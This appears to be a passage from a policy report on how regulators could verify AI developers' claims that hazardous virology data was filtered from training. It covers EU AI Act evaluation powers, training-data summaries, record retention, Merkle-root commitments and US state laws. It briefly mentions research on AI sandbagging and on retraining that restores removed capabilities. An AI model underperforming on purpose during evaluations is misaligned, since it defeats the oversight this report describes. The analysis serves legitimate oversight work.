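Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that withholds documents. Christoph calculates that 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A smaller developer that suspects its model would fail the evaluation might still prefer the fine. The implementing regulation's rules on time limits refer to periodic penalty payments, which normally grow each day a company refuses to comply, but neither the regulation nor Article 101 empowers the Commission to impose them.

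If the experts get access and find a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

If brief retraining restored the virology model's ability, the Commission would probably start by requesting the safeguards the developer had thought unnecessary, such as filters on dangerous questions or limits on customer fine-tuning. The developer could offer these during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make the offer legally binding and end the matter. Withdrawal is practical for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies once the developer has published the weights.

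The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and initial evidence of an infringement. A false removal claim would therefore not be enough unless the developer had also broken one of the Act's rules.

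A developer could challenge this power too. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither provision mentions emergency bans. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, authorizes interim measures in its own text. The Commission could respond that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that an interim measure only does so sooner, but no court has decided this yet.

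Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The developer can submit up to 50 pages of observations, plus evidence that does not count toward the limit, such as its own retraining trial. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical specialists can generally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not share it with the developer. An independent specialist working for the virology developer could therefore check the experts' methods without revealing another firm's secrets to the company.

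The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. A request for documents or access restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years, and court proceedings extend it. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for a false account of a filter well after the developer had retired the model.

Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, keep the information they collect secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The virology developer could not refuse access merely because its filter was confidential. But confidentiality also limits what others learn, and neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. A hospital or software company using the model might therefore never find out whether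 the evaluation supported the removal claim.

### Inspections, staff and developers abroad

Under Article 69 of the DSA, the Commission can enter a large platform's premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms, and demand explanations of its algorithms and data handling. Article 92 of the AI Act contains no comparable power. EU laws normally set out explicitly any power to enter a company's premises against its will, so any argument the Commission might make that "internal access" or employee-level access includes entering the office, because employees can, seems weak.

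The difference matters most for the process claim. Inspectors who arrive unannounced might find a second training corpus or engineers' messages about a failed filter. A developer that receives an access decision learns the purpose of the evaluation in advance and has time to prepare, or to delete material. The experts may then see only the systems the developer has set up for them.

The AI Office may also be able to gain access through the developer's products. Christoph described a version of the AI Omnibus amendments that would give the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems built by a developer on its own general-purpose model. EU product law allows market surveillance authorities to enter business premises. If the AI Office has the same powers over these systems, it might be able to inspect the company behind a chatbot, but only to check compliance with the rules that apply to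 the chatbot as a product.

The AI Office's small staff would also limit what it could evaluate. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. That experience would help more with fingerprinting servers than with judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

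Outside specialists can fill part of the gap. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces that FAR.AI will lead a group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the Act. FAR.AI researchers have also studied sandbagging with colleagues from Anthropic and UK AISI. This gives them experience needed to assess a removal claim, but the Commission would have to weigh those connections if it appointed them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an earlier AI Office workshop about qualifications and independence.

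Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Experts in Brussels can send questions to a model or run training on servers in the United States, so distance is not a great obstacle to testing. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would be harder. The Commission's main leverage would then be the developer's wish to keep selling to European customers, and a developer with few of them might leave the EU market.

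### Evaluations so far and Hungary's proposal

The Commission does not appear to have opened an Article 92 evaluation as of early December 2026. It could have started one quietly, since neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires a public announcement. On July 31, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, officials responding to the summer's hacking incidents said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission then used those powers to make formal requests for information, not for access to a model, although Euronews described the matter in October as an investigation.

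Hungary wants the EU to go further and in October published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team could join a company's development and testing of a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if it considered the model dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on December 1. He argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough, though he noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently called for independent outside experts in development and testing.

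For removal claims, the main advantage of having a team already inside the company would be timing. An Article 92 evaluation of the virology model would begin after training, when the experts could only reconstruct what the filter had done. A team already in place could watch the filter run, take its own sample of the rejected documents, and record fingerprints of the data and the finished weights. If its mandate covered both the model and the training data, it would not have to argue about whether "the model" includes the data.

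The proposal would probably require new legislation. Article 92 allows evaluations on particular grounds but does not provide for a permanent presence, and the Commission's authority over models still in testing is already disputed. A power to stop training would also go well beyond Article 93. In addition, a team that had approved a filter during training might be reluctant to admit later that the filter had failed.

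Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but does not settle what counts as safe or when testing should stop, decisions that developers still largely make themselves. For example, an EU team could watch the virology filter remove 98% of the relevant documents and still have no agreed standard for whether the remaining 2% were too many.

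## What public summaries of training data reveal

Customers and outside researchers depend largely on what developers disclose. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. The summary would do little to help check the virology developer's announcement, because it mostly covers what went into the model and the claim is about what the developer left out.

Article 53(1)(d) requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training data by the time it puts the model on the EU market, though the transition period for older models applies here too. Open-source developers that are exempt from preparing the confidential documentation must still publish the summary. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but many filtering claims mention only pre-training.

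### The template field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must complete.

| Field | What the developer provides | What it shows about a hazardous-data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model identification | Version name, release date, and any model on the EU market that it modified | Whether the model is based on an older, perhaps unfiltered one |
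| Size and type of data | A broad size range for each type of data; content, languages and latest collection date | Which languages the filter had to cover |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the rest | Which sources needed filtering, and possibly how the developer selected from them |
| Licensed and other private datasets | Whether it used any, and limited further details | Very little |
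| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Which sites might have supplied hazardous papers |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | Very little; customers' own fine-tuning data is excluded |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | Whether an unfiltered model supplied training text |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned documents | Whether material arrived by a route that a web filter would miss |
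| Copyright opt-outs | Steps taken to respect them | Nothing |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such content | Nothing about lawful science |
| Other processing | Optional | Whatever the developer volunteers |

The size ranges are too broad to show what a filter removed. The developer reports the total after filtering, and for text it chooses from three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. If the virology developer started with 15 trillion tokens and removed 8% of them, the remaining 13.8 trillion would still fall in the top range.

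Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, about a thousand times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models on hazardous biology. A collection of virology papers would appear, at most, in the general description of smaller datasets.

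The questions about large public datasets are more promising. A developer that used only part of one must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". The virology developer used only the pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, that passed its filter, so it arguably has to mention the filter here. It could reply that the question is about which snapshots of the archive it chose, and that the template treats filtering as a separate, later step. The Commission's notice does not settle which reading is correct.

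If a developer said it had excluded a website entirely, finding that site on the list of websites would contradict the claim. But the list provides little evidence that a developer removed material. A site might be missing only because it falls outside the top 10%, and a large archive of scientific papers would be listed whether or not the filter had removed its virology papers.

If the virology developer filtered its documents but then trained the model on synthetic text from an older model that had learned from unfiltered data, the new model could still learn some of what the filter removed. A reader who saw the names of the models that generated the text would at least know to ask about this.

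### Illegal content and lawful science

The field on illegal content is the only mandatory one directly about how a developer removed harmful material. It mentions blacklists, keywords and classifiers, which are also the main tools for filtering hazardous biology. But it covers only content illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized copies of protected works.

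Most of the material that a hazardous-biology filter removes is lawful, such as journal articles on how a virus spreads between animals, though a manual written to help terrorists make a toxin might count as terrorist content. The template also excludes "data selection practices", giving the example of choosing data to increase a model's capability. A developer could argue that removing lawful papers to reduce a capability is data selection too.

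A developer can therefore answer this field fully and truthfully without mentioning its virology filter. A reader could also mistake a statement about removing illegal content for evidence that the developer had filtered out dangerous science.

### What three developers published

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. As of December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it could not find one.

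OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but does not explain what it means by safety. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the version. The template asks for website names, but the summary lists categories, including academic and research repositories. These repositories probably hold virology papers, so any biology filter would have had to examine individual documents. OpenAI answered the optional question about other processing with "N/A".

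The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds little. Its one sentence on filtering gives only one purpose, reducing personal information.

OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI reported filtering harmful content from the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI had reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. But AIAL could not find a summary for gpt-oss, and the summary for GPT-4o is not due until August 2027. The Astra summary does not show whether OpenAI used these filters again.

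Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's advantage over guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge. This was an experiment, and readers might reasonably want to know whether Anthropic's products use the same method.

Evaluators cannot learn from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 whether Anthropic filtered hazardous content from the training data. The summary covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", and marks the optional field "Not applicable". The language field is more useful because it lists Basque, Breton and Korean among the training languages, so an evaluator could ask whether any hazardous-content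 filter worked as well in those languages as in English.

When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it attributed the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to filtering its pre-training data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and measures against illegal content, but does not mention biology or chemistry.

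According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scored 88.4% on WMDP's biology questions, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Whatever Meta filtered out, the model still had most of the knowledge that WMDP tests. The filter may still have worked, since WMDP leaves out the most dangerous material and Meta may have targeted only that. The report's section on chemical and biological safeguards focuses on refusals, although Meta notes that it does not describe every measure. A customer who heard only that Meta had filtered the training data could easily have expected a much lower score.

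Meta's summary gives April 8, 2026, as the model's release date but June 2026 as the latest date for its training data. Unless one of the dates is wrong, Meta trained the model further after releasing it and kept the same name. The safety report dates from April 28, so its test results may not describe the model that customers were using in July.

AIAL gave all three summaries a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its highest grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled. The lab also criticized statements that a company "may" use a filter, which leave unclear whether it used one on a particular model. OpenAI's answer on illegal content for GPT-6 Astra has the same problem, since it lists methods that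 its measures "may include".

### California's training-data law

AB 2013, a California law whose first deadline was January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. It covers AI systems released to the public since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and remains in force while xAI challenges it in court. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that developers must cover:

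- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
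- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The item on cleaning is broader than anything mandatory in the EU template because it is not limited to illegal content. A developer that removed virology protocols to keep its model from learning them should have to disclose that it processed the data and why. It does not have to explain how the filter worked or how much data it removed.

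The published documents are less informative than that item suggests. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's document groups the data for all its systems into a few kinds of sources, such as public material and data from partners. A reader would have trouble telling which parts apply to a particular model.

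In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston examines Anthropic's document in detail and finds no answer to whether the company trained its models on virology or research into biological threats. Johnston also blames the law, which requires developers to disclose when they first used their datasets, but not whether the data contained information about biological weapons or what steps they took to filter it. Johnston still considers Anthropic's disclosure possibly the best among its peers.

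In California, Anthropic described its training data as "billions of tokens", while in the EU it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. Johnston suspected that the California document had left out printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. In the EU summary, Anthropic mentioned "acquired physical texts" when asked about other sources. The two documents cover different sets of models, but the comparison suggests that developers reveal more when asked specific questions.

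### Whether the template should ask about filtering

The European Commission deliberately limited the detail in the summaries. The AI Act's explanatory text calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", mainly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, including the precise way developers select their data. Fortune quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that AI companies keep their pre-training methods secret because of competition and copyright risks. Officials who need more detail can request it confidentially.

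A very detailed summary could also help people restore the removed ability. A public list of the removed documents would make it much easier to assemble training text, and the filter's word list would also help.

These are good reasons to keep both lists private, but they do not justify omitting the filter from the summary. O'Brien and colleagues published figures on how much their filters removed and how accurate they were, and such figures do not help anyone find a dangerous document.

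In a filtering field, developers could be required to state which subjects they filtered, at which stages of training, and whether they removed whole documents or parts of them. They could also report the share of data removed, as a range, and the filter's error rate on a labeled sample. Specific questions would probably work better than an open box, which would invite more answers like "filtered for quality and safety". The virology developer would then have to publish an account that researchers could compare with its announcement and with their own tests.

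Without a field on filtering in the public summary, researchers cannot tell whether a developer tried to remove the most hazardous material. The Commission's notice recognizes that researchers have an interest in assessing the potential harms associated with training data. The Commission also already asks how developers remove illegal content, even though that content is not used for training. This weakens the legal objection that Article 53(1)(d) does not cover filtered-out material because it requires a summary of the content "used for training".

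The European Commission can revise the template if experience shows a need, but adding more detail may meet resistance. The campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges. Developers can already describe a filter in the optional field, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no substantive answer there.

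### What the AI Office can do about a deficient summary

The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, request corrections and impose the same fines as for withholding documents. AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the Office is investigating compliance. However, the European Commission has ruled out using this supervision to check whether individual works were in the training data, so the Office will not use the summary to look for particular virology papers.

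The European Commission has the strongest case when a summary is missing or omits something the template clearly requires. For example, it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to replace their categories of websites with actual domain names. Objecting to a summary that omits a hazardous-data filter would be harder, because no mandatory field clearly requires developers to disclose one. The Commission could argue that the filter should be disclosed under the selection of large public datasets. It could also request the information under Article 91, but the public might never see the reply.

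A false description of a filter would be easier to challenge than no description. Under the Commission's notice, developers should complete the summary accurately and in good faith. If the virology developer used the optional field to describe a filter that never ran, the Office could argue that the whole summary failed to meet that standard. The developer might respond that a voluntary statement cannot breach a duty to provide mandatory information. This question is not resolved in the template or the notice.

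## What records must be kept

To prove that a developer never ran a filter it had described, the AI Office would need records from the time of training, which the developer may no longer have. If the Commission asked the virology developer in 2029 for the processing logs behind its 2026 announcement, "We deleted them in 2027" could be a complete and truthful answer, and a fine would not recover the logs. The EU and three US states require developers to keep certain records for five years or more, but these are mostly written accounts of what the developer did, and a checker would want to compare them with the underlying data.

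The process claim is the hardest to verify once records have been deleted. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can test whether the model has the ability and whether retraining restores it, but checking what a filter removed in 2026 requires the code and data from that year.

### What a later check would need

An evaluator who arrives two years after training would need:

- a list of every document the model trained on, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each
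- the filter's code, version number, word list and thresholds, as they stood when the filter ran
- a random sample of the documents the filter removed
- for an unlearning claim, checkpoints from just before and just after the unlearning

The evaluator can compute the fingerprint of a known virology paper and look for a match in the list. This finds only exact copies, so the evaluator needs the documents themselves to find a translated or reworded protocol.

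The version number matters because developers revise their filters. If the virology developer kept only its current word list, an evaluator who reran the filter might catch protocols that the 2026 list had missed.

The sample of removed documents shows what kind of material the filter caught and how much of it was harmless, but not what the filter missed. Sampling the remaining documents would not help much. Suppose 10,000 virology protocols remained among 10 billion documents, or one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 documents would have only about a 10% chance of including even one. The evaluator would have to search the whole corpus, so the developer would have to keep it.

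The earlier checkpoint shows how much the model knew before the unlearning. The evaluator can also use it as a comparison model in a retraining trial. If the virology developer credited its filter with removing the capability, but the earlier checkpoint scored 70% on the biology test, then the filter did not remove it.

### Retention periods in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act does not specify how long a developer must keep its technical documentation, or whether it must save old versions when it updates the documentation.

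In the European Union's original 2024 text, Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market. A European developer has no equivalent retention period under Article 53 unless it has signed the Code of Practice.

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories also agree to keep previous versions of their model documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market. An evaluator could use these to see whether the description of the virology filter changed after someone questioned it. The Commission would have to ask for the old versions specifically, since signatories otherwise supply the most up-to-date information. Measure 1.3 also requires them to protect the documentation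 from "unintended alterations", but it does not cover deliberate ones.

The Code's safety chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to models with systemic risk. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. A signatory that relies on a filter must keep a detailed description of it, which should arguably include the version and thresholds. Unlearning should also count as a mitigation, since the Code gives changing the model's behavior for safety reasons as an example.

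Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the 10-year period does not clearly apply to those records. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. If the virology model helped someone carry out an attack, the developer would have to keep its analysis of the cause, including any failure of the filter.

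The Code implies a duty to keep raw evidence, because signatories must give the AI Office additional random samples of inputs and outputs from an evaluation if it asks for them. A developer that had deleted its test transcripts could not do this. The Code does not specify how long developers must keep the transcripts.

The retention periods can also end before the European Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine. If the virology developer gave a misleading answer about its filter nine years after launch, the Commission could fine it in year 14, but the developer could have destroyed the documentation in year 10.

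### Retention periods in three US states

The state rules apply to frontier developers, which are those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain safety documents but can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a developer that does so must keep the unredacted information for five years. The section gives no start date for the five years, though the natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication.

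This rule requires a developer to keep only the information it redacts, so a developer can avoid the duty by writing less in the first place. The virology developer would have to keep its filter's threshold if it published a paragraph on the filter with the threshold blacked out, but not if it wrote only that it "filtered the data".

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year rule for redacted information, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the rule remained in the final law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 went further. It required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol and testing records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, according to FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. That would have preserved the virology developer's test results,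 including how it had counted refusals. But the legislature repealed that version and replaced it with one closer to California's law.

The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office can add "reporting or publication requirements", but it is unclear whether the office could use this power to restore the rule on testing records.

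Illinois also requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years. In addition, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to keep an unredacted copy of each annual audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The words "a frontier model" could mean the model the auditor examined or any frontier model the company has deployed. On the broader reading, a company that always had a frontier model deployed could never discard a report.

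The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The developer does not have to keep that information and can forbid the auditor to copy or keep it. If the virology developer later deleted its filter logs, the report might be the only remaining evidence that anyone had seen them.

The penalty provisions in Illinois and New York do not list a failure to keep records. But both states penalize a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so deleting filter logs could lead to a penalty if the developer's framework promised to preserve them, and would be much less risky if it did not.

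| Duty | Minimum period | Closest it comes to the evidence a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54: technical documentation of non-EU developers | 10 years after the model goes on the market | A description of the filtering method |
| Code, Measure 1.1: current and earlier model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Earlier descriptions of the filtering method |
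| Code, Measure 10.1: mitigations and evaluations | 10 years after the model goes on the market | A detailed description of the filter or unlearning, arguably with version and thresholds |
| Code, Measure 9.4: serious incidents | 5 years after the incident or the documentation | An account of how a filter failed |
| California, New York and Illinois: redacted information | 5 years | Any filter details the developer wrote down and blacked out |
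| Illinois: audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | A description of what the auditor reviewed |

None of these duties expressly requires a developer to keep the training corpus, a document list, the filter code, a sample of removed documents or any checkpoint. The Code even assumes that developers will delete some weights, since its security duties for a model end once the developer has published or "securely deleted" the weights.

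### Orders to preserve evidence

Under *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* of the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission may take "necessary actions" to monitor large online platforms, which may include requiring them to retain all documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. The EU's procedural rules for the Act let the Commission set the terms.

The European Commission has already used this power on an AI product. In January 2026, it ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (2026). A spokesperson summarized the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them" (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). The order followed an outcry over sexualized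 images and extended an earlier one about X's algorithms. The Commission issued it before opening an investigation into Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*.

The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly authorize orders to retain records. Article 89 lets the AI Office take "necessary actions to monitor" developers of general-purpose models, but neither it nor the Commission's implementing regulation mentions retention. The Commission could argue that the Digital Services Act treats a retention order as one example of a necessary action, so the same words in the AI Act should include it. The developer could answer that legislators knew how to authorize such orders and chose not to in the AI Act. The developer's argument seems somewhat stronger, because a retention order imposes a new burden on a company.

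Interim measures might also be used to preserve records, since the regulation does not limit them to taking a model off the market. But the Commission would need initial evidence of an infringement, which it may not have before it sees the records. Requesting copies of the most important files early would be safer, because their survival would no longer depend on the developer.

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to the company, or rule against the company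 outright. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

These duties often begin too late. A launch announcement would rarely lead a company to expect a lawsuit, so the virology developer could delete its processing logs after 90 days under a routine schedule. A letter from a state attorney general would require the developer to keep its logs, but only those it still had. In 2022, OpenAI deleted two collections of books it had used to train earlier models. Authors began suing it over copyright the next year, and the parties later fought in court over its reasons for the deletion.

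### Legal and security reasons to delete

A training corpus contains personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep such data no longer than they need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. No law clearly obliges the virology developer to keep its corpus, so it would have trouble relying on the legal-obligation exception. An explicit retention duty would make it easier to keep the data lawfully.

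EU copyright law creates similar pressure to delete data. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It also lets research organizations keep copies to verify results, but that provision does not cover commercial developers. Lawsuits can also lead to deletion. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy book files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, subject to any duty to preserve evidence.

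Courts sometimes put preserving records ahead of privacy. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to erase. The order lasted several months. It covered outputs, not training data, but a dispute over training data could create the same conflict between preservation and privacy.

Security is a further reason to delete records. The UK government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to document their data and models, but also to dispose of data securely at the end of a system's life. The records most useful for checking a removal claim are also the most dangerous. A sample of the removed documents contains hazardous biology, and a checkpoint from before the unlearning still has the ability the developer wanted to remove. The developer should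 encrypt both and keep them offline, but it still has good reason not to make many copies.

### What storage would cost

The cost of storage is a much weaker excuse. Suppose the virology developer collected 15 trillion tokens of text in 10 billion documents and trained a model with a trillion parameters. A token takes about 4 bytes, a fingerprint 32 bytes and a parameter 2 bytes.

| Record | Calculation | Size |
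|---|---|---|
| Full corpus, including what the filter removed | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |
| Fingerprints of every document | 10 billion × 32 bytes | 320 gigabytes |
| Sample of 100,000 removed documents | 100,000 × 1,500 × 4 bytes | 600 megabytes |
| Checkpoints before and after unlearning | 2 × 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 4 terabytes |

The sample is already part of the full corpus, so the total is about 64.3 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, one copy would cost about $15,400 a year, or $154,000 over 10 years. Three copies would cost about $463,000 over the same period, slightly less than O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for models far smaller than this one. One copy of everything except the corpus would cost about $1,000 a year.

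Keeping enough data to repeat parts of the training run, as Choi and colleagues propose, would cost more. To resume training accurately, a developer also needs the optimizer state, a set of running averages that determines the next updates. If the optimizer state adds 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes. A hundred checkpoints would fill 1,400 terabytes and cost about $336,000 a year to store, which is still small next to the cost of training a leading model.

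### Publishing a fingerprint early

A developer can make later changes to its records detectable without showing the records to anyone, using what cryptographers call a commitment. It computes a fingerprint of a file and, on a known date, publishes the fingerprint or deposits it with a regulator. If the developer later hands over the file, an inspector computes the fingerprint again. A match shows that the file has not changed since that date, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

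One 32-byte fingerprint, called a Merkle root, can cover all 10 billion documents. To compute it, the developer fingerprints each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing and fingerprinting until one value remains. The root changes if anyone adds, removes or edits a document. To prove that a particular document is on the list, the developer needs to reveal only about 34 other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing.

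Verifying a filtering claim requires proof that a document is absent. The developer can make this proof possible by sorting the fingerprints in numerical order before computing the root. If a virology paper's fingerprint would fall between two neighboring entries, revealing those two entries shows that the paper is not in the list. The inspector must also confirm that the whole list is in order, which requires the 320 gigabytes of fingerprints but none of the documents.

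A developer facing copyright claims would want to publish only the root, because the full list would let any publisher test whether its articles were in the corpus. Short secrets need extra protection. If the filter's threshold is a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, an outsider could fingerprint all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it, and must keep that number for the later check.

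A commitment does not prove that the record was true when the developer committed to it. The virology developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one, or leave a folder of protocols off the list. To check that the weights came from the listed data, an inspector would have to repeat parts of the training or rely on a signed record that software made during the run. A developer could also publish several commitments and later reveal only the most convenient one, so each should name the model and training run it covers.

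A commitment also does not oblige the developer to keep the file. If the virology developer published its Merkle root in 2026 and deleted the corpus and the list in 2027, an inspector in 2029 would have the 32-byte root but nothing to compare it with.

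## State laws that require disclosure without outside checks

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and summarize their risk assessments, but neither law lets officials test a model. Both laws also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. The virology developer's launch announcement could therefore break state law, though it probably would not by itself break the EU's AI Act.

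### Which developers the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of the wording in the New York amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), is identical to that of the California law, as copied in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025).

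Both laws set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties, and all the penalties the attorneys general can seek, apply only to large frontier developers.

The virology model might fall just short of the threshold. If it has a trillion parameters and the developer trained it on 13.8 trillion tokens, the usual estimate is

6 × 1 trillion × 13.8 trillion ≈ 8.3 × 10^25 operations.

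But both laws also count operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so another 1.7 × 10^25 operations after pre-training would bring the model to the threshold. Suppose later training took the model past the threshold, and the developer's revenue makes it a large developer.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
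| Models covered | No express geographic limit | Those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
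| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No |
| Agency can add to what developers must report | No general power | Yes |
| Agency can test the model | No | No |

### What the virology developer would have to publish

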